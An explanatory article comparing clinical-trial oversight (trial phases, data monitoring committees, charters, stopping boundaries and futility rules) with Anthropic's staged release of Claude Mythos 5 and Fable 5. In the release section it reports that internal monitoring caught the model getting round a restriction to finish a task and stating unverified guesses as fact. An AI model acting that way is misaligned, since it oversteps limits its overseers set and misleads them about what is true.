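# Monitoring committees and fixed go/no-go criteria in clinical trials compared with AI release decisions

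## What are the stages of a drug trial and of an AI release?

Before a company can sell a new drug, it normally has to test it in people through a series of clinical trials. The first trials involve a few dozen people and the last involve hundreds or thousands, and a government regulator then judges the evidence. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) also release a powerful new model in steps, first to their own staff, then to selected outsiders, and finally to the public. In both industries, each step exposes more people to a product whose dangers the company does not yet fully know, so someone has to decide when the evidence is good enough to continue.

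### A blood-pressure pill, from first doses to approval

Baxdrostat is a pill for people whose blood pressure stays high despite taking other medicines. It blocks an enzyme the body needs to make aldosterone, a hormone that raises blood pressure by making the kidneys hold on to salt. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States, approved it on 14 May 2026, according to epocrates, a reference service for doctors.

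A trial's sponsor is the company or institution that starts it, pays for it and is responsible for it. The small firm CinCor Pharma sponsored the early work on baxdrostat. AstraZeneca then took the drug over, a bet that Fierce Pharma's *AstraZeneca notches key FDA nod in hypertension* describes as having paid off. The doctors who recruit and treat the participants are the investigators. An ethics board has to approve the protocol, the written plan of the study, before anyone enrols. *Initial analysis of viral dynamics and circulating viral variants* reports that a central board at the firm Advarra approved the protocol for Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine trial.

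FDA's *Step 3*, the agency's public guide to clinical research, says a sponsor must submit animal data, manufacturing details and its protocols before a trial begins. FDA staff then have 30 days to let the trial begin or impose a clinical hold, which delays or stops it. Holds are rare, and staff more often send comments meant to improve the trial. Many large trials also have a data monitoring committee (DMC), a group of outside experts who see the accumulating results by treatment arm and advise the sponsor to continue, change or stop the trial. A sponsor that does without a DMC should explain why, according to *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for trial protocols.

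The FDA's guide gives these rough figures for the three phases that come before approval:

| Phase | Participants | Length | What researchers want to learn | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 20 to 100, often healthy volunteers | Several months | How the body handles the drug, which doses it tolerates, acute side effects | About 70% |
| II | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | More about side effects, and early signs of benefit | About 33% |
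| III | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Whether the drug benefits a specific population; rarer side effects | 25–30% |

Together, these shares mean that only six or seven of every 100 drugs that enter Phase I get through Phase III. The participant numbers are approximate. Moderna's Phase III trial enrolled 30,420 volunteers at 99 US centres, according to *From Bench to the Clinic*, a review of mRNA vaccines. Vaccine trials need this many people because most participants will not catch the disease during the study, and researchers can only compare the groups once enough people have fallen ill.

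*Results from a phase 1, randomized, double-blind, multiple ascending dose study* (Freeman, Bond and colleagues, 2022) describes a ten-day Phase I study of baxdrostat in healthy volunteers, who took a placebo or one of four daily doses from 0.5 to 5 milligrams. Fifty-four people completed it, with no deaths or serious adverse events. A study like this cannot show that the drug helps patients, because the volunteers are healthy.

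Phase II moved on to patients. Most of the terms that trial rules depend on come in at this stage. An endpoint is the outcome a trial measures to decide whether a treatment works or harms. In the Phase II trial BrigHTN, it was the change in systolic blood pressure (the upper number in a reading) after 12 weeks. Randomisation means that chance decides which participants get the drug, so the groups differ only by luck at the start. Blinding means that participants, and in a double-blind trial their doctors too, do not know who got the drug.

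BrigHTN's results show why a trial needs a comparison group. *Baxdrostat for uncontrolled and resistant hypertension: are we ready to change clinical practice?* reports that the trial randomised 275 patients. Blood pressure fell by 20.3 points (millimetres of mercury) on the 2-milligram dose and by 9.4 points on placebo. The drug's own effect was therefore about 11 points, with a p-value below 0.001. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the drug did nothing. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as significant, so about one in twenty trials of a useless drug will show a significant difference by chance. Such a result is called a false positive.

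A second Phase II trial, HALO, failed. Its patients had less stubborn high blood pressure, and after eight weeks no dose did significantly better than placebo, on which blood pressure fell by a large 16.6 points. Flack, Azizi and colleagues (2025), in *Baxdrostat for uncontrolled and resistant hypertension*, the design paper for Phase III, suspect that many patients did not take their pills, because more than a third had very little of the drug in their blood. *Baxdrostat*, a review of the drug's development, suggests that the drug works best in people who make too much aldosterone. Both explanations are plausible, but both came after the results, and several of Flack's co-authors work for AstraZeneca. Flack and colleagues also describe a reanalysis of only the patients with enough drug in their blood, which showed a benefit of 7.9 points. But people who take their pills reliably may differ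 from people who do not, so that figure could only justify running another trial.

The other trial was BaxHTN, the main Phase III study. It enrolled 796 patients and randomly assigned them to three equal groups, which took 1 milligram, 2 milligrams or placebo. For two weeks before randomisation, Flack and colleagues gave every patient a placebo, partly under staff observation, to reduce the placebo effect that had been a problem in HALO. They also named a single primary endpoint, the change in systolic pressure at Week 12. According to the review, systolic pressure fell by 14.5 and 15.7 points on the two doses and by 5.8 on placebo, and 2–3% of patients had raised potassium, a known risk of such drugs. BaxHTN was a pivotal trial, one on which a regulator bases its approval decision, and the American College of Cardiology's *FDA Update* (2026) names it as the basis for the approval. FDA guidance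 ordinarily calls for adequate data from two large controlled trials, and AstraZeneca was running two smaller Phase III studies alongside BaxHTN.

### One AI model, two releases

Anthropic, a US AI developer, launched Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Both are versions of the same large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text and can answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. They differ in their safeguards and in who may use them. Between them, they went through all three release stages: internal use, limited release to selected outsiders, and general release to the public.

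Anthropic's staff used early versions of the model in their daily research and engineering. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's published account of the model's tests and risks, reports that the model stated an unverified guess as fact in 41 of 886 sampled uses. Automatic monitoring of internal traffic also found that the model got round a restriction to finish a task in fewer than one in 10,000 outputs. Anthropic concluded mainly from this everyday use that the model could not yet replace the company's researchers. Its safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards they call for, requires this judgment, among others. Before the launch, Anthropic also gave versions of the model to pilot users outside the company and to two testing organisations, the non-profit METR and the UK government's AI Security Institute.

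Limited release had begun with an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026 Anthropic judged that it was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release to the public, and gave it only to a small group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software, under the name Project Glasswing. In June those partners could upgrade to Mythos 5 with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, and Anthropic said in its launch post that it would soon give selected biology researchers access on similar terms.

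Fable 5 was the general release. Separate AI systems called classifiers detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival product, and an older, weaker Anthropic model answers instead. According to Anthropic's early figures, more than 95% of sessions never trigger the switch. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier, the company had held that no existing safeguards were sufficient for a model of this kind. Anthropic followed the same pattern on 1 September, releasing Fable 5.1 to everyone and Mythos 5.1 only to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

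These stages differ from trial phases in purpose as well as speed. A trial phase is an experiment with a comparison group and an endpoint, and the sponsor usually waits for its result before starting the next phase. In a release stage, people use the model and Anthropic learns from that use, but most of the formal testing happens before and around the stage. Some of these tests are very small. One experiment on chemical weapons compared seven chemists who had the model with three who had only the internet. Apart from pilot users, Mythos 5 had no limited release of its own before the public received Fable 5.

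The dangers also differ. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, an essay by a physician who has worked in clinical trials, points out that drug trials test whether a product harms the people who take it and are not designed to catch buyers who use it to harm others. The risk of such misuse is the main reason for Anthropic's split release. Trial sponsors choose Phase I volunteers partly because they are healthy enough to bear the risk, whereas Anthropic chose its Glasswing partners because it trusted them with a tool for breaking into computers.

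### Three questions for both systems

Drug trials and AI releases can be compared by asking whether the company fixed its criteria before it saw the data, whether anyone outside the company sees the data, and whether that outsider can stop the next step. Until 2026, AI developers decided more or less alone. That is still the usual short answer, but it now needs qualifying.

The timing of the criteria matters because of false positives. If a sponsor measures 20 unrelated outcomes for a useless drug, with the usual cut-off of 0.05 for each, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A sponsor free to choose its endpoint afterwards could therefore make a useless drug appear to work. To guard against this, sponsors pre-specify the criteria, which means writing them down, with a date that others can check, before seeing the data they will be used to judge. BaxHTN's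 Week 12 endpoint is a pre-specified criterion. Anthropic did state a condition in April for opening Mythos-level models to all users, which was that its safeguards be strong enough to prevent misuse reliably. It was up to Anthropic to judge whether they were strong enough.

People outside the company review a drug's trial results. *The rationale and study design of two phase II trials* describes two trials of a Boehringer Ingelheim liver drug in which an independent committee meets every quarter to review unblinded results. After the last trial, the regulator's own statisticians and doctors examine the evidence. The essay on AI labs and drug companies describes independent safety committees, ethics committees and auditors as "not a standard" in AI development. Outside testers did examine Mythos 5 before its launch, but Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself. METR received little further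 information from the company and wrote that a more confident assessment would require more time, more tests and more information from the developer. The AI Security Institute was still testing Fable 5's safeguards on the day of release.

In drug trials, the data monitoring committee has limited power to stop a trial. For example, the protocol *Effect of high-dose intravenous vitamin C on organ support-free days*, for a trial in severe inflammation of the pancreas, sets statistical thresholds in advance and gives an independent committee the results at the halfway point, but the committee can only recommend that the trial continue, change or end. The regulator holds the firm veto, through the clinical hold at the start and the approval decision at the end. In AI, Anthropic treats its outside testers' findings as one input to its own launch decisions. Governments can also intervene. Anthropic's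 *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how a US export-control order, three days after the launch, led the company to suspend both models for all users until the end of June.

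## How does a data monitoring committee work, and what can it make a sponsor do?

A data monitoring committee advises the sponsor, but in nearly every trial it cannot force the sponsor to follow its recommendations. Sponsors seldom reject them, mainly because ethics boards, doctors and regulators may learn what the committee advised.

### Origins in government heart trials

Some trials had monitoring committees by the early 1960s, according to FDA's guidance to sponsors, *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006). Most were large trials, funded by US government bodies such as the National Institutes of Health (NIH), that tested whether a treatment prevented deaths or heart attacks. An outside advisory group formally proposed such committees in 1967, in a report to the National Heart Institute, part of the NIH, on how to organise studies that run in many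 hospitals at once. Researchers call it the Greenberg Report, after the group's chair, the statistician Bernard Greenberg.

The group reasoned that someone has to review the results while a trial is still running, because the participants may be coming to harm, and that the people who designed and run the trial may not be able to judge early signs of trouble objectively. It recommended a formal committee, with experts from outside the trial, to review the accumulating data on safety, effectiveness and the conduct of the study. The institute's Coronary Drug Project was one of the first trials to have such a committee. It compared five drug treatments with placebo in more than 8,000 men who had survived a heart attack, and dropped three of the five before the planned end.

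Drug companies began using monitoring committees much later, mostly from the 1990s. FDA gives several reasons. More company trials had death or serious illness as their endpoint, and more were joint projects with government agencies that often required a committee. Scientists had also become more aware that stopping a trial early for benefit can give a misleading answer, and ethics boards were asking who was monitoring patients in trials spread across many hospitals. FDA (2001) presented its draft guidance at a public meeting, with sessions on which trials need a committee and how independent it should be. It published the final version in March 2006.

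### Members and conflicts of interest

The sponsor usually appoints the members of a data monitoring committee (DMC). It may do so together with the trial's steering committee, if there is one, which oversees the running of the trial and is made up of investigators, other experts and sponsor staff. A DMC can have as few as three members. Most are doctors who specialise in the disease, and FDA expects at least one statistician who knows how to analyse data that are still coming in. The DMC for a trial with unusual risks may also include an ethicist. Some DMCs include a person with the disease or a close relative of one, but generally not a participant in the trial, because participants who knew the early results might stop taking their assigned treatment.

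FDA recommends that committee members have no continuing financial relationship with the sponsor apart from their fee for serving. Investigators in the trial should not serve, since a doctor who knows which arm is ahead might recruit or monitor patients differently. FDA also warns of an "intellectual" conflict of interest, meaning strong views, known to others, about which treatment is better.

These rules leave a good deal to judgment. Ellenberg's *Protecting Clinical Trial Participants and Protecting Data Integrity* (2012) points out that the more a scientist knows about a field, the more likely they are to have some connection with any study in it. Sponsors' employees and the trial's investigators should clearly be excluded. Ellenberg also asks whether to exclude people who own a little of the company's stock, have worked on another trial of the same product, or give paid talks for the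 company. Sponsors often, but not always, exclude them.

In its 2006 guidance, FDA acknowledged that a committee's independence is a matter of degree, because the sponsor generally chooses its members, defines its job and pays for its work.

### The charter

A committee works under a charter, which either the sponsor or the committee may draft and the other then accepts. The Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative (CTTI), a partnership that includes regulators, companies and universities, advises both sides to agree on the charter before the first patient enrols (CTTI, 2025). If they agreed on it later, results already seen could shape the rules, as they could shape the choice of an endpoint.

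The charter normally covers:

- who the members are and how the committee deals with conflicts of interest
- how often it meets, and who may attend which part
- who prepares the reports and who may read them
- the statistical plan for interim analyses, including any stopping boundaries, and whether the committee has to follow them
- how it sends recommendations to the sponsor, and what happens if the two disagree

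FDA may ask to see the charter before the trial starts. As part of approving a trial in Germany, the federal regulator and the ethics committee have to check that a proper charter describes how the monitoring committee will work, according to Fischer's *Das Data Monitoring Committee* (2020).

Experienced members complain that charters have become too detailed. DeMets (2013) observes in *Data monitoring committees* that charters increasingly resemble legal contracts to be followed to the letter, which experience shows is often impossible. Fleming and colleagues agree in a paper with the same main title. They want charters to set out principles, since overly rigid procedures can compromise a committee's independence. They also prefer that committees reach recommendations by consensus rather than by vote. Fixed rules protect against a sponsor that wants to bend them, but members may face a problem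 that nobody foresaw when they signed the charter.

### From the data to the recommendation

The hospitals send their data to a coordinating centre, which checks them. A separate statistician, or a small statistical group, then sorts the patients by treatment arm and writes a report for the committee. This person, whom FDA calls the independent statistician, is not a member of the committee and should have no part in decisions about the trial's design.

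A trial has a DMC so that someone can compare the arms while it is running. FDA gives the example of a drug for patients with coronary artery disease. Some of these patients will have heart attacks with or without the drug, so a doctor who sees one heart attack cannot tell whether the drug caused it. Only a comparison of the two arms can show whether the drug raises the rate of heart attacks. Ethics boards and investigators do not normally see that comparison during the trial, and the DMC is often the only oversight group that does.

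A meeting usually has an open session and a closed one. In the open session, sponsor staff, investigators and sometimes FDA representatives join the members to discuss matters such as recruitment, dropouts and late data, using figures for the whole trial. In the closed session, the members study the results by arm, which the independent statistician presents. They look at deaths, other serious side effects and the main endpoint together, since a risk that is unacceptable in a useless drug may be acceptable in one that saves lives. CTTI recommends that members be free to ask for extra analyses, or call an extra meeting, without telling the sponsor. Telling the sponsor would suggest that something had happened.

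The committee usually recommends that the trial continue unchanged. It can also recommend ending the trial, pausing enrolment until a question is settled, or changing the trial, for instance by dropping a dose or warning participants of a new risk. CTTI advises sending recommendations to a leadership group with the authority to act on them, rather than to the people who run the trial day to day.

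The committee tells the sponsor very little. If it wants no changes, FDA suggests that the committee's written report may be as short as "The DMC recommends that the study continue as designed." If it wants a change, it should explain the reasons clearly but share only as much data as the sponsor needs to decide. The committee keeps separate minutes of the closed session and generally shows them to nobody outside until the trial is over.

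### Why the sponsor stays blind

One reason to keep a trial's interim results from the company paying for it is to prevent leaks. The more people know which arm is ahead, the more likely doctors and patients are to find out. Patients might then refuse to join, or drop out of what looks like the losing arm. FDA notes that even a careful employee may give something away through facial expression or body language.

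The more important reason to keep the sponsor blind to interim results is that this leaves it free to change the trial. Trials with a DMC often last for years, and in that time a competitor may publish results, a new test may appear or recruitment may run late. The sponsor may then have good grounds to change an endpoint or to stop enrolling one group of patients. It can do so without suspicion if it has not seen the results by arm. Otherwise, it may be choosing the endpoint on which its drug is ahead, and even an honest sponsor cannot show that the knowledge had no influence. FDA calls the resulting bias "unavoidable, but unmeasurable".

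FDA's 2006 guidance adds that keeping the sponsor blind to interim results may help it avoid trouble under securities law. Employees who knew that a drug was working could trade the company's shares on that knowledge, and a company that knew would have to consider what to tell its investors.

Keeping a sponsor fully blind is hard because even results pooled across both arms can hint at a drug's effect. Suppose a sponsor expects 10% of patients on placebo to die, and 7% of all patients in a trial with two equal arms have died so far. If the placebo patients are dying at the expected rate, only 4% of those on the drug have died. That inference may be wrong, since the trial may have enrolled healthier patients than expected. Still, FDA considers pooled results potentially informative and advises sponsors to limit them to staff who need them for their work. It also treats results shown separately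 for each arm as unblinded, even when the arms are labeled only A and B.

Sponsors sometimes want to look at interim results early for business reasons, such as deciding whether to build a factory. They do not need FDA's permission, but the agency recommends that they talk to it first. It also advises them to put the question in writing, preferably so that the committee can answer yes or no, to tell only the few employees who need the answer, and to keep those employees out of the trial's management from then on. The sponsor should also disclose the early look when it reports the results. FDA says these steps reduce the risks but do not remove them. In some trials, doctors expect severe side effects, and the sponsor has good reason to follow unblinded safety data throughout.

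### What the law requires

US regulations require sponsors to monitor their trials, but they require a DMC only for emergency research that cannot wait for consent, for example when patients arrive unconscious after their heart has stopped. Under section 50.24 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (21 CFR 50.24), an ethics board may approve such a trial without the consent of every participant if the trial meets several conditions, including having an independent data monitoring committee.

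For every other trial, FDA offers only recommendations. Its guidance documents explain that "should" means something is suggested but not required. The 2006 guidance calls a DMC advisory "in almost all cases" and adds that FDA will rarely, if ever, tell a sponsor which decision to make. The 2024 draft revision also leaves the final decision on stopping to the sponsor.

The international guideline on good clinical practice, E6, takes the same position. It is issued by the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree common rules. The third revision, E6(R3), adopted in January 2025, defines an independent data monitoring committee as one that the sponsor "may" establish. ICH has since adopted a second annex, on trials that collect data from a wider range of sources, according to RAPS's *ICH adopts GCP Annex 2, announces progress on other guidelines*.

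Most committees therefore exist because funders, ethics boards or journals expect them, rather than because the law requires them. The NIH and the US Department of Veterans Affairs require them in certain trials they fund. FDA advises ethics boards to ask about a committee when a trial carries a risk of serious harm or enrols vulnerable people. Many journals endorse the SPIRIT guideline, which calls for sponsors without a committee to explain why.

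Nobody has an exact count of the trials that have a data monitoring committee (DMC). Tharmanathan, Calvert and colleagues (2008), in *The use of interim data and Data Monitoring Committee recommendations*, found that 470 (27%) of 1,772 randomised trials published in eight leading medical journals between June 2000 and May 2005 reported a DMC. The share was lower among trials that included children, where *A systematic review of the reporting of Data Monitoring Committees' roles* found a DMC in 89 of 648 reports (14%). Both studies may have missed committees that the reports didn't mention. But leading journals favour large and important trials, which are the most likely to have a DMC. Both counts are also old, and FDA says that the use of DMCs has grown since 2006. The US trial registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, has a field for DMCs, but sponsors may leave it empty.

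### FDA's 2006 guidance and its 2024 draft

FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) is a draft that would replace the agency's 2006 guidance. FDA revised its advice because practice had changed. Smaller trials now have committees, some committees oversee all the trials of a drug, and charters have grown longer. Committees also help run adaptive trials, in which the sponsor plans in advance to change a feature such as the trial's size, depending on early results.

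| | 2006 guidance | 2024 draft |
|---|---|---|
| When to have a committee | Trials that compare rates of death or serious illness; most trials do not need one | Strongly recommended if participants risk death or serious illness; also useful in rare diseases and some early trials |
| Charter | Committees typically have one | Every committee should have one, and all members should accept it before any interim analysis |
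| Sponsor staff in closed sessions | Substantial disadvantages, but "not entirely without rationale" | Only members and the reporting statistician should attend |
| Analysis by the sponsor's own statistician | Generally discouraged, acceptable behind secure barriers | An external statistician protects the trial best |
| Members' financial ties | None continuing with the sponsor | None continuing with the sponsor or its direct competitors |
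| Final decision on stopping | Sponsor | Sponsor |

The draft tightens the separation between sponsor and committee but gives the committee no new authority. Under it, a committee may recommend a change that the adaptive plan already provides for, but it should not redesign the trial after seeing results by arm. Otherwise nobody could tell whether those results had prompted the new design, and the same problem arises when a sponsor has seen early results.

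In July 2026, FDA's web page for the draft described it as neither final nor in effect, and in September the agency still listed the 2006 version as final. FDA's *Newly Added Guidance Documents*, which lists what its drug centre has issued, includes nothing on monitoring committees in 2026 up to 20 October. The 2006 guidance also had a long wait, spending more than four years as a draft.

### Why sponsors usually follow the advice

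A committee's advice about harm can trigger legal duties for the sponsor. If a committee recommends a change because serious and unexpected side effects are more common on the drug, FDA's rules require the sponsor to investigate whether it must report the finding. If the sponsor concludes there is a reasonable possibility that the drug was responsible, it must report to FDA and all the investigators. If it finds an unreasonable and significant risk, it must stop the trials concerned. The sponsor makes these judgments itself, knowing that a group of experts has put its concern in writing.

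The sponsor also cannot count on keeping a disagreement with the committee private. CTTI recommends that the two first try to settle it, and that the sponsor decide if they cannot. The sponsor should then send its decision, its reasons and the committee's written recommendation to the regulators and ethics boards, which may act on their own assessment. An ethics board can withdraw its approval for the hospitals it oversees. It will not have seen the results for each trial arm, so a committee's recommendation to stop may be the strongest evidence it receives.

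A sponsor cannot run a trial without investigators. They have their own duties to their patients and are generally responsible for passing significant new information to their ethics boards. An investigator who learns that the committee wanted to stop a trial for safety reasons has little reason to enrol more patients.

After the trial ends, FDA may ask for the minutes of the committee's closed sessions and the data behind each interim analysis. A sponsor that wants approval therefore has to expect FDA reviewers to compare what the committee advised with what the sponsor did. FDA can also impose a clinical hold during the trial, whatever the sponsor has decided.

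Liability adds to the pressure. If a sponsor overrode written advice to stop and patients were then injured, that advice would be obvious evidence in a lawsuit. DeMets warns that committee members also risk being sued, often without indemnification (a promise by someone else to cover the cost). This risk may make members more careful, but it may also deter good candidates, and DeMets already sees a serious shortage of experienced people.

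All of this works best when the committee's concern is safety. If the committee recommends stopping for futility, continuing may waste the sponsor's money but may not put participants in any particular danger, so an ethics board has less reason to step in.

CTTI (2021) convened experts to review a survey and focus groups on how DMCs work, in which committee members reported that they could act independently and that sponsors almost always accepted their recommendations. This is encouraging, but most recommendations are to continue the trial as planned, and a sponsor gives up nothing by accepting those. The overall acceptance rate doesn't show how often sponsors accept advice that costs them money.

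In the same survey, only six of 72 members had received any formal training for the role. *Ethical preparedness of data monitoring committees (DMCs) to oversee international clinical trials* reports interviews with 22 members from Africa, the Americas, South Asia and the UK. Most said they had learned on the job, and many described recruitment as somewhat exclusive. If sponsors keep inviting people from a small circle, a member who hopes for another invitation has some reason to avoid friction with them. Asking members whether they feel independent is not a good way to find out how much this incentive matters.

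## How do stopping boundaries work?

The charter of a data monitoring committee normally includes stopping boundaries, which set how large the difference between the trial's arms must be at each interim analysis to support ending the trial. Most boundaries are stricter than the usual significance test, because a committee that applied the usual test at every meeting would often stop trials of useless drugs. The boundaries now in common use date from 1971 to 1983. They keep false positives rare, but a trial that stops early for benefit still tends to overestimate the drug's benefit.

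### Why repeated looks mislead

Committees usually track a test statistic called z, which is the difference between the two arms divided by its standard error, the typical size of a difference that chance alone would produce. If a drug does nothing, z is above 1.96 or below −1.96 in 5% of trials, so a z of 1.96 corresponds to the usual p-value cut-off of 0.05.

That 5% assumes a single analysis at the end. Suppose a committee instead analyses the data five times, after each fifth of the patients, and stops whenever z passes 1.96 in either direction. If the drug is useless, z still drifts up and down by chance as patients come in, and each analysis is another opportunity for it to be past the limit. The textbook *Statistical Monitoring of Clinical Trials* (Proschan, Lan and Wittes, 2006) gives the chance of at least one false positive as 14.2%. Five separate experiments would give 1 − 0.95⁵,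 or 22.6%. The figure is lower here because each analysis includes all the patients from the earlier ones, so the five results tend to agree.

The false-positive rate keeps rising with more looks, to 19.3% for ten and 24.8% for twenty, and it approaches 100% as the number of looks grows without limit. If each analysis has many times more patients than the one before, successive analyses share little of their data, and the rate for five looks can come close to the 22.6% expected from five independent tests.

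The statistician Peter Armitage and colleagues published calculations of this kind in 1969, but in a form few doctors could follow. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) credits McPherson, one of those colleagues, with explaining the problem to doctors. His two-page note in the *New England Journal of Medicine* showed that ten looks at the data raise the false-positive rate to nearly 20%, and that a p-value cut-off of 1.07% at each look brings it back to 5%.

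Analysing the data only once would avoid the problem, but patients join a trial one after another, and later patients could receive a treatment that earlier results already show to be worse. Pocock (1977), in *Group sequential methods in design and analysis of clinical-trials*, therefore called trials of fixed size ethically unjustified. Testing after every patient is often impracticable, so he proposed dividing patients into equal groups and testing all the data so far after each group. This is called a group sequential design.

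### Three boundaries for five looks

The table gives the z-score that a trial must reach at each of five equally spaced analyses under the three best-known methods. The matching p-value, calculated as if there had been only one analysis, is in brackets.

| Share of data | Haybittle-Peto | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3 (0.0027) | 2.41 (0.016) | 4.56 (0.000005) |
| 40% | 3 (0.0027) | 2.41 (0.016) | 3.23 (0.0012) |
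| 60% | 3 (0.0027) | 2.41 (0.016) | 2.63 (0.0085) |
| 80% | 3 (0.0027) | 2.41 (0.016) | 2.28 (0.023) |
| 100% | 1.96 (0.05) | 2.41 (0.016) | 2.04 (0.041) |

J. L. Haybittle proposed the simplest method in 1971. It requires a z of 3 to stop at any interim analysis and the ordinary 1.96 at the end. The false positive rate is slightly above 5%. Each interim look adds at most 0.27 percentage points, so with four looks the rate cannot exceed 6.1%, and it is lower in practice because the looks share data. Richard Peto and colleagues later recommended a similar rule, which *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) gives as a p-value below 0.001 at each interim look and 0.05 at the end. A stricter version lowers the final cut-off to 0.046 to offset the false positives added by four interim looks, and works for any kind of test. Proschan and colleagues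 object to the sudden drop in the required z at the end, which means that a drug with a z of 2.9 at the fourth analysis has not passed but one with 1.97 at the fifth has.

Pocock's method uses the same z cut-off at every look, chosen so that the total false-positive rate is exactly 5%. For five looks the cut-off is 2.41. A trial that finishes with a z of 2.2 (a p-value of 0.028) therefore fails, although it would have succeeded without the interim looks. Sponsors dislike accepting a stricter final cut-off for the sake of analyses that usually change nothing. Proschan and colleagues note that Pocock now advises against the method, though some committees use it to monitor safety.

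### Why O'Brien-Fleming is so strict early on

Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published their stopping boundary in 1979. In a trial with five analyses, the boundary at analysis k is 2.04 × √(5/k), which is 4.56 at the first analysis.

Under this formula, a trial that is on the boundary at any analysis would be expected to finish exactly on the final boundary if the drug had no effect on any later patient. For example, a trial with a z of 4.56 after a fifth of the data would, in that case, be expected to finish with a z of 2.04. A trial therefore crosses the boundary early only if the patients so far have supplied as much evidence as the whole trial needs. Crossing at the first analysis requires a measured effect five times as large as crossing at the final one.

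The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial used an O'Brien-Fleming boundary. It randomised 3,837 heart attack survivors to propranolol, a drug that slows the heart, or placebo, and compared deaths. DeMets and Lan (1994), in *Interim analysis*, give two reasons for choosing this boundary. First, its final cut-off is close to 1.96, so the trial did not need more patients than already planned. Second, early results are unreliable in ways that a p-value does not capture: there are few deaths, the first patients may differ from later ones, and randomisation may not yet have balanced the arms.

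The trial's committee planned seven meetings. At the fifth, z was just short of the boundary. At the sixth it was 2.82, above the boundary of 2.23, but the committee did not stop the trial automatically. The results showed that propranolol worked for about three years, and stopping meant giving up the chance to learn whether it still helped after five. After a long discussion, the members decided that doctors had to know the results, and the trial ended almost a year early.

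*Exhausting the type I error level in event-driven group-sequential designs* (2025) reports that, at least in its authors' experience, O'Brien-Fleming boundaries or close approximations have since become the usual choice for trials with one main endpoint. It adds that a trial that stops early has less information about side effects, and that a very large benefit helps make up for this.

### Spending the false-positive rate

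The Pocock and O'Brien-Fleming methods both require the number of looks at the data to be fixed in advance, and they assume equal amounts of new data between looks. The heart attack trial did not meet the second condition, because its committee met on calendar dates and the number of new deaths varied between meetings. Critics also asked what would have happened to the boundaries if the committee had added a meeting.

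Lan and DeMets (1983), in *Discrete sequential boundaries for clinical trials*, showed how to set stopping boundaries without fixing the number or timing of interim looks at the data in advance. The protocol instead specifies an alpha-spending function, which sets how much of the total allowed false-positive rate, alpha (α), the trial may have used once it has a fraction t of its planned data. When the endpoint is death, t is the number of deaths so far divided by the number expected by the end, regardless of how much time has passed.

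Their version of O'Brien-Fleming is

α(t) = 2 − 2Φ(z/√t)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a useless drug produces a z-score below x, and the z in the formula is 1.96 if α is 0.05. When half the data are in, 1.96/√0.5 is 2.77 and Φ(2.77) is 0.9972, so α(0.5) is about 0.0056, a ninth of the total α. This calculation is for a one-sided test, which counts only results that favour the drug. A two-sided test applies the function separately in each direction with an α of 0.025, and uses about 0.003 in total by the halfway point.

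Lan and DeMets also gave a function that resembles Pocock's boundary, α × ln(1 + (e − 1)t), and one that spends evenly, α × t. For a one-sided 5% test they compare as follows:

| Share of data | O'Brien-Fleming type | Even spending | Pocock type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0001 | 0.0125 | 0.0179 |
| 50% | 0.0056 | 0.0250 | 0.0310 |
| 75% | 0.0236 | 0.0375 | 0.0414 |
| 100% | 0.0500 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

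The statistician calculates the boundaries from the budget one look at a time. At the first look, the boundary is the z-value that a useless drug would exceed with probability α(t). At each later look, it is set so that a useless drug's probability of crossing for the first time at that look equals the part of the budget that has become available since the previous look. The calculation uses only the times of past and present looks, so a committee that planned to look at just the halfway point and the end can add a look at 75% if something worries it. It would have 0.0236 − 0.0056 = 0.018 to spend at that look, and 0.0264 would remain for the end.

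A committee could abuse this freedom by scheduling extra meetings when z nears the boundary, in the hope of seeing it cross. DeMets and Lan report that the damage is small with the usual functions, even if the committee more than doubles the number of looks after seeing a strong trend. Abuse doubled the false-positive rate in the worst case that Proschan and two colleagues could construct, which used a function chosen for the purpose. With common functions, deliberate timing did no more harm than could easily happen by accident. Sponsors still usually state the expected number of looks, according to *Adaptive designs in critical care trials*.

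*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, part of a guideline on reporting trials, asks researchers to explain their interim analyses and stopping guidelines. One of its examples planned a single interim analysis, when about half the participants had completed 28 days. The p-value had to be below 0.00312 at that analysis or below 0.04761 at the final one. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) describes newer methods that stay valid however many times the data are analyzed. These could suit a product that its maker monitors continuously, such as a newly released AI model.

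### Stopping for futility

Committees also stop trials that are unlikely to succeed. They often judge this by conditional power, the probability that the trial will end with a significant result, given the data so far and an assumption about the patients still to come. Proschan and colleagues give the formula, which for a two-sided 5% test is

Φ((z√t + θ(1 − t) − 1.96) / √(1 − t))

The first term, z√t, is what the data so far contribute to the final z. The second is what the remaining patients are expected to add, where θ is the average final z that a whole trial would produce under the assumed effect. The sum minus 1.96 is the expected margin of success or failure, and √(1 − t) is the typical size of the chance variation from the remaining patients.

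If a trial has collected half its data and has a z-score of 0.5, patients on the drug are doing slightly better, but chance could easily explain the difference. The data so far contribute 0.5 × √0.5 = 0.35 to the final z-score.

If the current trend continues, the second half of the trial will add another 0.35. The expected final z is then 0.71, which is 1.25 short of 1.96. Dividing that gap by √0.5 gives 1.77 standard deviations, so the chance of success is 3.8%.

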